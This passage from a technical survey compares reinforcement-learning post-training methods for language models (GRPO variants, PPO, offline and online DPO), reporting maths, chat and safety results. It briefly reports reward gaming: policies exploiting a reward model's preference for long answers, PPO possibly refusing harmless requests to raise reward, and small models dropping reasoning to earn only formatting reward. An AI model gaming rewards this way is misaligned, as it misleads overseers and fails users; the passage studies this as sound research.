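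*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty and makes four main changes. It raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, because 1.2 leaves little room for unlikely but useful tokens to become more common. It also replaces uniform groups, in which the answers are all right or all wrong, with mixed ones, weights all tokens in a group equally, and phases in a penalty as answers approach the length limit. Together these changes raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's AIME 2024 score from 30 with plain GRPO to 50. Replacing uniform groups was the last change added and brought 8 of those points. But when Lian trained on a number game in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the results were best with that step switched off. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that DAPO's token weighting is now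 the standard GRPO loss in common software, so experiments labelled "GRPO" may not use the original formula.

GSPO, or group sequence policy optimisation, clips whole answers instead of individual tokens. Ratios for individual tokens can make training unstable when answers are long, so GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios. If an answer has two tokens with ratios of 1.5 and 0.7, both get 1.02. *HISPO* (2026) notes the drawback that GSPO doesn't distinguish between the parts of a long chain of reasoning. The ratio may also matter only for clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared versions of GSPO that kept the clipping but either used or omitted the ratio as a weight, and their learning curves mostly overlapped.

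### GRPO with other rewards

GRPO needs only a numerical score for each answer, so the score can come from a reward model rather than a checker. *DeepSeekMath* argues that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, because they are usually trained on comparisons between answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used both rule-based rewards and reward models. Training began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. GRPO then trained the model on reasoning tasks, with rules that rewarded accuracy, correct format and consistent use of one language. The next stage was SFT on about 800,000 examples, which combined selected answers from the model with material unrelated to reasoning. A final GRPO stage covered all kinds of prompts, with rule-based rewards for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*,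 the reward models were feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. DeepSeek-R1 is therefore evidence about GRPO with mixed rewards, and its behaviour on harmful requests can't be attributed to rule-based rewards alone.

GRPO can turn noise in a reward model's scores into full-sized updates, a problem that checkers mostly avoid. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so eight answers with nearly identical scores get advantages as large as eight answers of very different quality, even if the small differences are only noise.

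### What GRPO optimises

Loss of scale also changes the policy that GRPO aims for. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where training would settle if clipping played no role. Let a(y) be the average advantage that answer y would get in groups written by the final policy. Since the advantages in any group add up to zero, their result simplifies to

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-a(y)/\beta}$$

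for every answer that the final policy still gives. RLHF's optimum instead multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

In the earlier example, two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.5. RLHF's optimal policy gives the better answer with a probability of 0.88, while GRPO settles at 0.81 with groups of two and 0.95 with very large groups. If the better answer's reward were only 0.01 higher than the other's, RLHF's probability would fall to 0.505. GRPO's would stay the same, because in this example they depend only on which answer has the higher reward, not on the size of the difference.

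The form of the KL penalty also contributes to the difference. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's penalty behaves like the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. Averaging over the policy's answers and removing the division by the standard deviation would give an optimum of the same form as RLHF's. None of this applies to runs without a KL penalty, such as those in *DAPO* and Liu and colleagues' work, because their objective does not include the reference model.

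### How GRPO is related to DPO

With groups of two, GRPO becomes a pairwise comparison. The mean lies halfway between the two rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the better answer always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, unless they tie, in which case both get 0.

Larger groups with right-or-wrong rewards also reduce to a comparison. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that if k of the G answers are right, and one ignores clipping and the division by length, the direction of GRPO's update is

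$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\left(\overline{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{right}}\mid x)}-\overline{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{wrong}}\mid x)}\right)$$

where the bars mark averages over the right and the wrong answers. For two right answers in eight, the factor in front is 0.433. DPO's update contains the same kind of difference, between a chosen and a rejected answer, with a different positive factor. Given the same pair, both methods therefore push the policy in the same direction but with different strength.

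Wu and colleagues conclude that GRPO works because it contrasts good answers with bad ones, and that large groups are not needed for a precise average. They compared groups of 2 and 16 in five combinations of model and maths dataset. Groups of 2 kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the generated answers and 21% of the training time. Some losses were larger, including a drop from 69.7% to 64.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems. Lian found that larger groups made training more stable and more accurate, so the best group size probably depends on the task. Hard questions are one reason, because if the policy succeeds 10% of the time, both answers in a group of two will be wrong 81% of the time, leaving no good answer to contrast with a bad one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends larger groups for hard questions.

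GRPO and DPO are related only in the form of their updates. The factor that scales DPO's update shrinks as the policy learns a preference pair, while GRPO's depends on how many answers in the group are right. DPO also lacks GRPO's clipping, which limits how far a batch can move a token's probability.

More importantly, offline DPO takes its pairs from stored answers, while GRPO compares answers the policy has just generated. The formal result therefore doesn't remove offline DPO's coverage problem or imply that the two methods will perform equally well.

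*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives a group-based update without assuming which policy wrote the answers, so GRPO's update could in principle also use answers from an older policy.

### What each recipe costs

| Recipe | Models needed | Answers generated during training | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, value network, reward model, reference model | Usually one per prompt | Preferences, to train the reward model |
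| Offline DPO | Policy, reference model | None | Preference pairs |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy, reward model, usually a reference model | Several per prompt | Usually preferences, to train the reward model |
| GRPO with a checker | Policy, plus a reference model if there is a KL penalty | Several per prompt | A correct answer or a test for each prompt |

*SPPO*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, describes PPO's memory use and GRPO's repeated sampling as obstacles for long reasoning tasks. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, generation takes about 60% of training time. In one experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues cut training from 8.5 hours to about 2 hours by reducing the group from 16 answers to 2. Offline DPO doesn't require generating answers during training, but someone must collect and label them beforehand.

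Automatic checkers reduce the need for human judgement but still need suitable questions. *DAPO* collected 17,000 maths problems and used a language model to rewrite questions where necessary so that every answer was a whole number, which a program could mark reliably. Once the questions are ready, marking each answer takes almost no work. For open-ended requests, where no such check exists, GRPO needs a reward model or another judge.

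## PPO and DPO on the same preference data

Several research groups have trained models with PPO and DPO on the same preferences, and they disagree about which method works better. PPO did better in two papers from 2024. In a much larger comparison by Google Research in 2025, DPO clearly beat PPO, and a Polish group found in 2026 that both methods made a model much safer. The theory allows any of these results, because Shi and colleagues' guarantee that both methods reach the best policy holds only under conditions that real models rarely meet. Besides the update rule, the experiments differed in their preference pairs and in how much work went into PPO, and one let DPO train on new answers.

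### The dataset made more difference than the method

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Meta's Llama 2, on five preference datasets with each method. For PPO, they trained a reward model of the same size on the same pairs, then had the policy generate new answers to the same prompts. The average below covers 11 benchmarks in six groups. The safety score combines XSTest with ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, so it reflects more than refusals.

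| Training preferences | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. Switching DPO from the worst dataset to the best raised its score by 6.3 points. DPO trained on UltraFeedback also beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets. A developer with mediocre preference data would therefore have gained more from better data than from switching to PPO.

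Ivison and colleagues also compared 14 preference datasets using DPO alone, with average scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0. The best results came from synthetic data with separate grades for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. On UltraFeedback, choosing the better answer by the average of these grades gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 for a single overall grade. HelpSteer, which also has separate grades, did about as well with 9,270 examples as HH-RLHF did with 158,530. Good preference data mainly improved truthfulness and instruction following. Factual knowledge barely changed with any dataset, so this kind of training seems to affect how a model answers more than what it knows.

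### PPO's lead in reasoning and code

The 0.7-point average combines larger differences on individual skills. PPO was 2.9 points ahead in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, about level in factual knowledge and instruction following, and 2.5 behind in truthfulness. Its lead was most consistent in coding, where it beat DPO on all five datasets. PPO's coding score was always above the starting model's 45.1, while DPO's was below it on three datasets. The reasoning lead comes mostly from Nectar, where PPO scored 5.4 points higher. On the other four datasets, the difference ranged from −1.0 to +1.1.

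Models trained with PPO were far more likely to write out their reasoning when given a maths problem, even when the prompt contained no worked example. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this may explain the improvement in reasoning. PPO and DPO tied on average across the three instruction-following tests, although PPO beat DPO on both versions of AlpacaEval, by 3.4 points on the newer one. PPO must therefore have scored about 3 points or more below DPO on the third test, IFEval, whose requirements a program can check.

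*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), by Xu and colleagues, reports a much wider gap on competitive programming. On CodeContest, a collection of competition problems, offline DPO failed to produce a model that wrote working programs. A 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the problems when allowed to generate 1,000 programs for each and submit ten, compared with 16.4% for DeepMind's earlier AlphaCode.

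In that experiment, PPO's reward came from running each program against tests, and each of DPO's pairs contained a program that passed and one that failed, so neither method learned from human preferences. PPO could also generate and test new programs during training, while DPO had only the stored ones. The result is good evidence for training online with a checker, but it does not show that PPO would have had the same advantage with a learned reward model.

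### Safety depends on which pairs the model sees

PPO's 2.3-point safety lead in Ivison and colleagues' experiment comes from one of the five datasets. On preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare the answers of two models, PPO scored 12.1 points higher than DPO on safety. On the other four datasets it scored 0.2 points lower on average. Training on the Chatbot Arena data made the model less safe with both methods, and Ivison and colleagues infer that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. PPO shifted the model toward such answers less than DPO did. This is useful when the data are bad, but it is weak evidence about how PPO performs on preferences meant to teach safety.

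Xu and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF, a preference dataset that also labels each answer as safe or unsafe. A model fine-tuned only on general-purpose examples answered safely 55.4% of the time after DPO. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%. It reached 95.8% when they also removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. PPO exceeded 99% without removing those pairs.

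In the paper's main safety comparison, DPO was trained on filtered preference pairs and PPO on unfiltered ones. Filtering helped DPO, so this difference can't explain PPO's lead. It did not help PPO in the same way, because the PPO model trained on filtered pairs refused too much.

Filtering helped DPO, probably because one answer in each pair is marked as chosen even when both are unsafe, and DPO raises that answer's probability relative to the other. If such pairs are common, much of the training teaches the model to prefer one kind of harmful answer over another. This fits Gopalan and colleagues' result that DPO favours the most frequent comparisons when the policy can't fit them all.

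The choice of pairs may also explain why a later paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), found DPO about as safe as PPO. The researchers took their safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF and kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, a filter similar to the one that had helped DPO in Xu and colleagues' experiment. They combined these pairs with general instruction data and trained LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, using PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO combines a preference loss with imitation.

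The evaluation covered factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity (offering a constructive alternative when refusing). A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, did most of the judging. Its judgments matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time on whether an answer was harmful, but only 63.2% on conciseness. The table gives the rate of harmful responses, sampled with little randomness, on new prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and on two other sets of harmful requests.

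| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| Best of 16 SFT answers | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |

DPO was safer than PPO on two of the three sets and less safe on DataAdvisor. For the last row, the researchers used PPO's reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting model. This helped very little on DataAdvisor, partly because the 16 answers were very similar. When the answers were sampled more randomly, the rate fell to 73.9%, still far above PPO's 2.0%. Training against the reward model thus produced refusals that the starting model rarely wrote, and selecting among its answers could not do the same.

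DPO did not repeat its good result on Qwen2, where the harmful response rate after training was still about 42% on both BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. Janiak and colleagues did not run PPO on Qwen2, so they compared the two methods on only a single old model.

### PPO and false refusals

The DPO and PPO models rarely refused harmless requests, so their low harmful response rates did not come from refusing everything. With little randomness in sampling, neither model refused more than 2.7% of the harmless requests in any test set. With more randomness, the PPO model's rate reached 5.2% on one test set. Most of these requests were ordinary instructions and few would have sounded dangerous, so a model could refuse few of them and still refuse many of the prompts in XSTest.

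PPO's low false-refusal rate was also partly the result of tuning. Janiak and colleagues saw false refusals rise steeply when the policy's KL divergence from the starting model exceeded 6, so they adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence lower. Xu and colleagues' filtered PPO run also refused too many harmless requests. A plausible explanation is that a reward model trained mostly on pairs where the refusal wins learns to score refusals highly in general. PPO could then increase the reward by refusing harmless requests too, a form of over-optimisation. Neither experiment tested this directly, but both are reasons to measure over-refusal throughout a PPO run.

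DPO's refusals were more constructive than PPO's. On PKU-SafeRLHF, DPO's proactivity score was 90.0%, compared with 56.9% for PPO. However, the DPO model also wrote long answers to harmless questions. Janiak and colleagues conclude that PPO best balances proactivity with conciseness, but their figures conflict on this point. PPO's conciseness score on ordinary instructions is 64.2% in one table, but its failure rate on the same test is 69.4% in another, which would mean a score of 30.6%. PPO's factuality figures also conflict. Its harmful response rates are consistent across the tables, so the safety comparison is more reliable than the claim about balance.

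### When DPO also trains online

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from the 2024 papers. The team compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and responding to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, HH-RLHF. A 2-billion-parameter reward model supplied the rewards. The team also trained summarisers using a rule that rewarded word overlap with a reference summary and penalised length.

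In the final test, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model on 200 prompts. DPO won 69% of the comparisons on both the summary and dialogue tasks. PPO won 58% on summaries and 59% on dialogue, while GRPO won 75% on summaries and 68% on dialogue. REINFORCE with a baseline, an older and simpler method than PPO, won 69% on both. It makes an answer more likely when the answer's reward exceeds the expected level, and it does not clip the update.

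The paper also lists best-of-N cloning and IPO, a variant of DPO, among its top performers. Best-of-N cloning generates several answers and trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring one. Both did well on summaries, where IPO had a win rate of 69% and best-of-N cloning 68%. On the dialogue task, IPO won 51% and best-of-N cloning 58%, both slightly behind PPO.

However, Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, so it could learn from its own recent answers as PPO does. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, only PPO had that advantage. Xu and colleagues had also run repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers labelled by a reward model, which brought its safety rate close to PPO's, but it still did worse than PPO on code.

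Online training can explain how DPO caught up with PPO, but not why PPO then fell behind. GRPO and REINFORCE also trained online and did better than PPO, so PPO's weaker results must have another cause.

### Judge noise and reward model size

Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge was right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a true win rate of w would appear as

$$0.7w+0.3(1-w)=0.3+0.4w$$

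Random mistakes by the judge therefore shrink the differences between methods. If all the mistakes were random, DPO's 11-point lead on summaries would correspond to a true lead of about 27 points. GRPO's 75% would correspond to a true win rate above 100%, which is impossible, so either some mistakes were not random or GRPO scored high by chance in this sample. A judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, could favour one method.

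With 200 prompts per test, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of nearly 5 points if the samples are independent. DPO's lead over PPO is a little more than twice that on each task, so it is probably not due to chance. Most differences among the leading methods are too small to rank them.

A second set of win rates makes it even harder to attribute PPO's weak results to the judge. Spangher and colleagues also judged the answers with a 2-billion-parameter reward model, apparently the same one that had supplied the rewards in training. PPO won only 54% on summaries and 57% on the dialogue task, while DPO won 62% and 67% and GRPO 65% and 63%. If this was the training reward model, PPO did a poor job of raising the score it was trained to maximise, and a better judge would not have fixed that.

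The small reward model is not a convincing explanation either, because GRPO and REINFORCE used the same one and did well. Spangher and colleagues do note that training with a reward model gets harder when both it and the policy are small.

Ivison and colleagues tested the effect of reward model size by replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The larger model was clearly better at judging answers. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 61.0 for the smaller one. Using it to select the best of several answers from the starting model raised average performance by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. Yet PPO's overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Mathematics was the exception, with accuracy on GSM8K problems rising from 53% to 58%.

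Training the reward model on more varied data did not help overall. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a mixture of datasets had the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, but the policy trained with it averaged only 61.6. Ivison and colleagues also found that choosing prompts similar to the test questions could improve mathematics scores but had little effect on the overall average. PPO had already beaten DPO with the smaller reward model and the original prompts, so its lead did not require a large reward model.

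### PPO needs more careful tuning

Spangher and colleagues tried three values for each of three settings with every algorithm, but the settings did not matter equally to every method. All algorithms shared the first two, the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty. The third was the strength of regularisation for DPO and the group size for GRPO. For PPO it was only the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated answers are. They did not vary PPO's clipping limit, its batch size or the training of its value network.

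Xu and colleagues identified three other details that made PPO work. They rescaled the advantages within each batch to keep their size stable, and they used large batches, which helped most on code. They also updated the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the policy's weights, whereas standard RLHF keeps it frozen. They reasoned that a fixed reference can hold the policy too close to its starting point on difficult tasks.

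Spangher and colleagues blame PPO's design more than its tuning. They argue that PPO restrains the policy twice, by clipping each update and by penalising distance from the reference model, and that doing both can be too conservative. This fits Xu and colleagues' experience with the reference model. But Spangher and colleagues never varied the clipping limit in their search, so their results can't show whether PPO is inherently too conservative or just needed different settings. The best learning rate was the lowest one tried for PPO on two of the three tasks and for DPO on all three, so even lower rates might have changed the scores of both.

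Tuning could also account for a lead as small as the 0.7 points by which PPO beat DPO in Ivison and colleagues' 2024 comparison. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a later model in the same series as Tülu 2, includes PPO runs with a reward model trained on DPO's preference pairs. Changing the KL coefficient from 0.0325 to 0.05, with the other listed settings unchanged, raised PPO's average on the project's own tests from 54.5 to 55.5.

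## Offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO given the same reward

In Spangher and colleagues' experiments, DPO trained the model on its own recent answers and beat PPO. Measuring how much those answers contributed requires running DPO with and without them under the same reward. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions. They compared offline DPO, online DPO, versions between the two, and GRPO. A checker supplied the reward for maths, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B supplied it for chat.

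### From offline to online in steps

Each run used two copies of the model, one that generated answers and one that was trained on them. After every s updates, the generating copy received the trained copy's current weights. With s = 1, the answers always came from the latest policy, so training was online. In the offline runs, the generating copy was never updated, so every answer came from the starting model. Lanchantin and colleagues call anything in between semi-online. They tried updating the generating copy every 10 and every 100 updates for maths, and every 5 and every 10 for chat.

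Offline DPO usually trains on human preferences, often between answers that other models wrote. In these experiments, the offline runs instead used the starting model's own answers, labeled by the same checker or reward model as in the other runs. The source of the labels therefore can't explain a difference between offline and online DPO.

The maths problems came from NuminaMath, a large collection of school and competition questions. The team removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, which left about 261,000. The checker compared each final answer with a reference answer and accepted equivalent forms, such as 2/4 for 1/2. For DPO, the team used one right answer, picked at random, as chosen and one wrong answer as rejected. Questions whose answers were all right or all wrong gave no pair, so DPO skipped them, and GRPO learns nothing from such questions either.

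The chat experiments used 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a record of real conversations with ChatGPT, as prompts. Training ran for 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, or about 48 passes through the messages. DPO paired the answer that Athene-RM-8B scored highest with the one it scored lowest, while GRPO used the raw scores of all the answers in the group. This version of GRPO left out the same two divisions as Dr. GRPO.

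### Fresh answers mattered more than the update rule

The maths scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem.

| Maths training | MATH500 | NuminaMath test | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
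| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved just over half of online DPO's gain on MATH500. Online DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6 points, too little to rank them given that Li found standard deviations of up to 2 points between training runs. Averaging fifty attempts per problem removes most of the sampling noise but doesn't reduce the variation between runs. The five-point gap between offline and online DPO is more convincing, especially as the other two tests show gaps of 3 to 4 points in the same direction.

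The chat results use GPT-4o as the judge.

| Chat training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 5 updates | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training on old answers reduced the gains more in this experiment. Offline DPO achieved a quarter of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval and less than half of it on Arena-Hard. Online DPO did better than GRPO on AlpacaEval but worse on Arena-Hard.

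Lanchantin and colleagues repeated the judging with an older version of GPT-4. Offline DPO again scored far lower on AlpacaEval, at 53.2 against 83.1 for online DPO and 75.2 for GRPO. On Arena-Hard, online DPO scored 60.1 and GRPO 55.0, so the two judges rank these two methods differently. Online DPO's measured gain on AlpacaEval also depended on the judge, at 56 points with the older GPT-4 and 31 with GPT-4o.

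The chat runs isolate the effect of training on newly generated answers better than the maths runs do, because all the DPO versions in chat used the same training settings. In maths, online and semi-online DPO updated the reference model along with the copy of the model that generated answers, while offline DPO and GRPO kept the reference model frozen. Part of online DPO's lead over offline DPO in maths could therefore come from updating the reference model.

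GRPO's MATH500 score also depended on the number of answers per question. It was 55.7 with four answers, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with twelve. If the team had tried only four, online DPO would have appeared three points better than GRPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether DPO suffered from using only two answers per question by pairing every right answer with every wrong one. This made no substantial difference, and neither did adding a small amount of the GRPO loss. These results are not very surprising, because the two methods' updates are similar in form.

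### Why slightly old answers work

DPO's loss can be computed for pairs of answers from any source, but the pairs should include the kinds of answers that the current policy gives. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, ten updates change the policy very little, and even after a hundred it probably still makes most of the same mistakes, so training on answers from a slightly older version of the policy still corrects them.

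In offline training, the answers in the preference pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. The policy keeps being trained to avoid errors it no longer makes, and the pairs don't include any new errors it develops. This is the coverage problem again, and it gets worse as training continues. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

The best refresh interval depends on how fast the policy changes. Refreshing every 100 updates worked for maths but was too unstable for chat. The chat prompts filled only about 31 batches, so the model would have seen each one three times between refreshes. The chat runs also used β = 0.01 instead of 0.1, which lets the policy move much further from the reference model before DPO's updates weaken.

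Semi-online training could save time, because the copy of the model that writes answers can respond to all the prompts for the next interval in parallel instead of waiting for each update. The time saved depends on the software. GRPO might also work with slightly old answers, but Lanchantin and colleagues tested it only with fresh ones. They noted that the usual correction for old answers lacks a proof when every token in an answer shares one advantage.

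Online DPO also seems to have largely avoided likelihood displacement. The team tried a common remedy, adding an imitation term to keep the chosen answers probable, but it brought no benefit. They explain that the chosen answers' probabilities were not falling much without it.

However, DPO training often became unstable and suddenly diverged. Raising epsilon, an optimiser constant that shrinks the steps when the gradient is close to zero, made this less common.

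### Chat training made the model worse at maths

Lanchantin and colleagues next tested each model on the task it had not been trained on, and then combined the two tasks. They used only online DPO for this, with GPT-4o as the chat judge.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
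| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Maths and chat mixed | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the MATH500 score by 12.4 points, more than maths training had raised it. Some of the drop could be because the model followed the answer format less often, not because it got worse at maths, since the maths prompt asked for the result in a fixed closing sentence. Still, a developer who looked only at the chat scores would have missed a serious regression.

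The order of training made a large difference. Training on chat last left the model worse at maths than when it started, while training on maths last recovered its maths ability and also improved its chat. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that chat improved because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard include some maths and coding requests, on which a checker's reward can help.

Mixing maths and chat prompts in every batch, with a separate reward for each, kept nearly all of the maths gain and produced slightly higher chat scores than the chat-only run. This is the simplest way to avoid the regression, though not all of the chat improvement comes from mixing. The chat-only run used 1,000 prompts, while the mixed run used 50,000 chat prompts and the run that ended with chat used 100,000.

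These tests can't show whether GRPO or offline DPO would have lost as much maths performance. The reward is a likely cause of the loss, because nothing in the chat runs specifically favoured correct calculations. GRPO with the same reward model wouldn't have specifically favoured them either.

Lanchantin and colleagues did not measure refusals in any of their runs. Training could have weakened the starting model's refusals as it weakened its maths, or Athene-RM-8B's scores could have strengthened them. The capability results don't indicate which is more likely.

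### Answers that grew, shrank or lost variety

Athene-RM-8B tends to score longer answers higher, and the policies learned to exploit this. Their answers generally grew longer during training in the online and semi-online chat runs. The team did not penalise length during training, but they chose the final version of each model by its length-corrected reward and used chat tests that also correct for length.

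Some of the improvement in chat may still be stylistic. After chat-only training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-Instruct. On MATH500, the larger model scored 67.2 and the smaller one 35.0. The smaller model had probably learned to write answers that the judge rates highly, without becoming more capable in general.

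In maths, online DPO with a frozen reference model could make answers extremely short, and accuracy fell. At the start of training, the model's shorter answers were more likely to be right than its longer ones, perhaps because easy problems need less work, and online DPO could push this pattern too far. Updating the reference model during training prevented the collapse, and answers then gradually grew longer. This is slightly surprising, because a moving reference no longer ties the policy to its starting point. Xu and colleagues also got better results from PPO with a slowly moving reference.

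Similar problems occur in Countdown, a number puzzle in which the model must combine several numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used GRPO with a reward of 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.9 for a correct solution. Their smaller models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, often stopped writing out any reasoning and earned only the formatting reward. Some runs later began to reason again, and larger groups of answers early in training made this more likely. The 7-billion-parameter model avoided the problem, possibly because it solved enough puzzles from the start for reasoning to increase its reward.

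Lian also saw answers shrink during GRPO training on Countdown when the KL penalty was small, sometimes until they contained no reasoning. Increasing the reward for correct format helped, because the format rules required a complete answer.

Online and semi-online maths training also reduced variety, with both DPO and GRPO. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell sharply. A model with very low entropy gives almost the same answer every time, so more of its groups of answers will be all right or all wrong and provide no training signal. Measured entropy did not fall in the offline runs, but the team measured it on the training answers, which all came from the starting model. Offline DPO may therefore have reduced the trained policy's entropy undetected.

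Entropy fell less in the chat runs, where scores vary continuously and a model can keep improving by small amounts. Adding an entropy bonus to DPO's maths training did not reliably stabilise the training. Lian found that a similar bonus in PPO kept the policy more exploratory but lowered its accuracy.

### Results from other starting models

Experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues show that using answers generated before training began can worsen DPO's results by much more than the difference between online DPO and GRPO. They tested only one starting model, with 8 billion parameters, and name this as a limitation. The finding may not hold for larger models or for base models that have had no instruction training.

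DPO did less well in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths, on NuminaMath problems with a checker. Iterative DPO, which alternates between writing new answers and training on them, averaged 48.8% on three maths tests, while GRPO averaged 56.3%. Most of the gap came from Minerva Math, where DPO scored 31.2% and GRPO 45.5%.

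Differences in how often the model generated new answers may explain some of the disagreement. Iterative DPO typically trains on a whole set of pairs before generating new answers, so it lies somewhere between offline and semi-online training. Xiong and colleagues also used different software for DPO than for the other methods. Their result gives reason to doubt that DPO with newer answers always matches GRPO, but it doesn't directly contradict the Meta experiment, which used frequent refreshes.

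Xiong and colleagues also tested rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers. It averaged 52.3% when the model generated new answers frequently, and 56.1% when PPO's ratio and clipping were added, almost the same as GRPO. They concluded that GRPO's main advantage over a simpler reinforcement learning method was that it ignores questions to which every answer is wrong. DPO in the Meta experiment also skipped those questions, which may be one reason it performed about as well as GRPO.

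Refreshing the answers only a few times may not be enough to match GRPO. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a synthetic counting task, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and the same prompts and checker. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher, and three rounds of newly written answers closed about 30% of that gap (3.2 points). The researchers fixed their predictions and success criterion before any training and used three seeds per method. This makes the result more trustworthy than most, but it covers only one narrow task.

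### PPO against GRPO with a checker

Lanchantin and colleagues did not run PPO, but several other groups have compared it with GRPO using the same checker. Both methods train online, so the age of the answers they train on matters little in this comparison.

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on Countdown for 250 updates. PPO reached an average reward of 0.5665 and GRPO 0.5747. Accuracy made up 90% of the reward and format 10%, so even if the whole difference came from accuracy, it would be less than one percentage point. They found no significant difference and chose PPO for their main experiments because they considered it more stable across settings.

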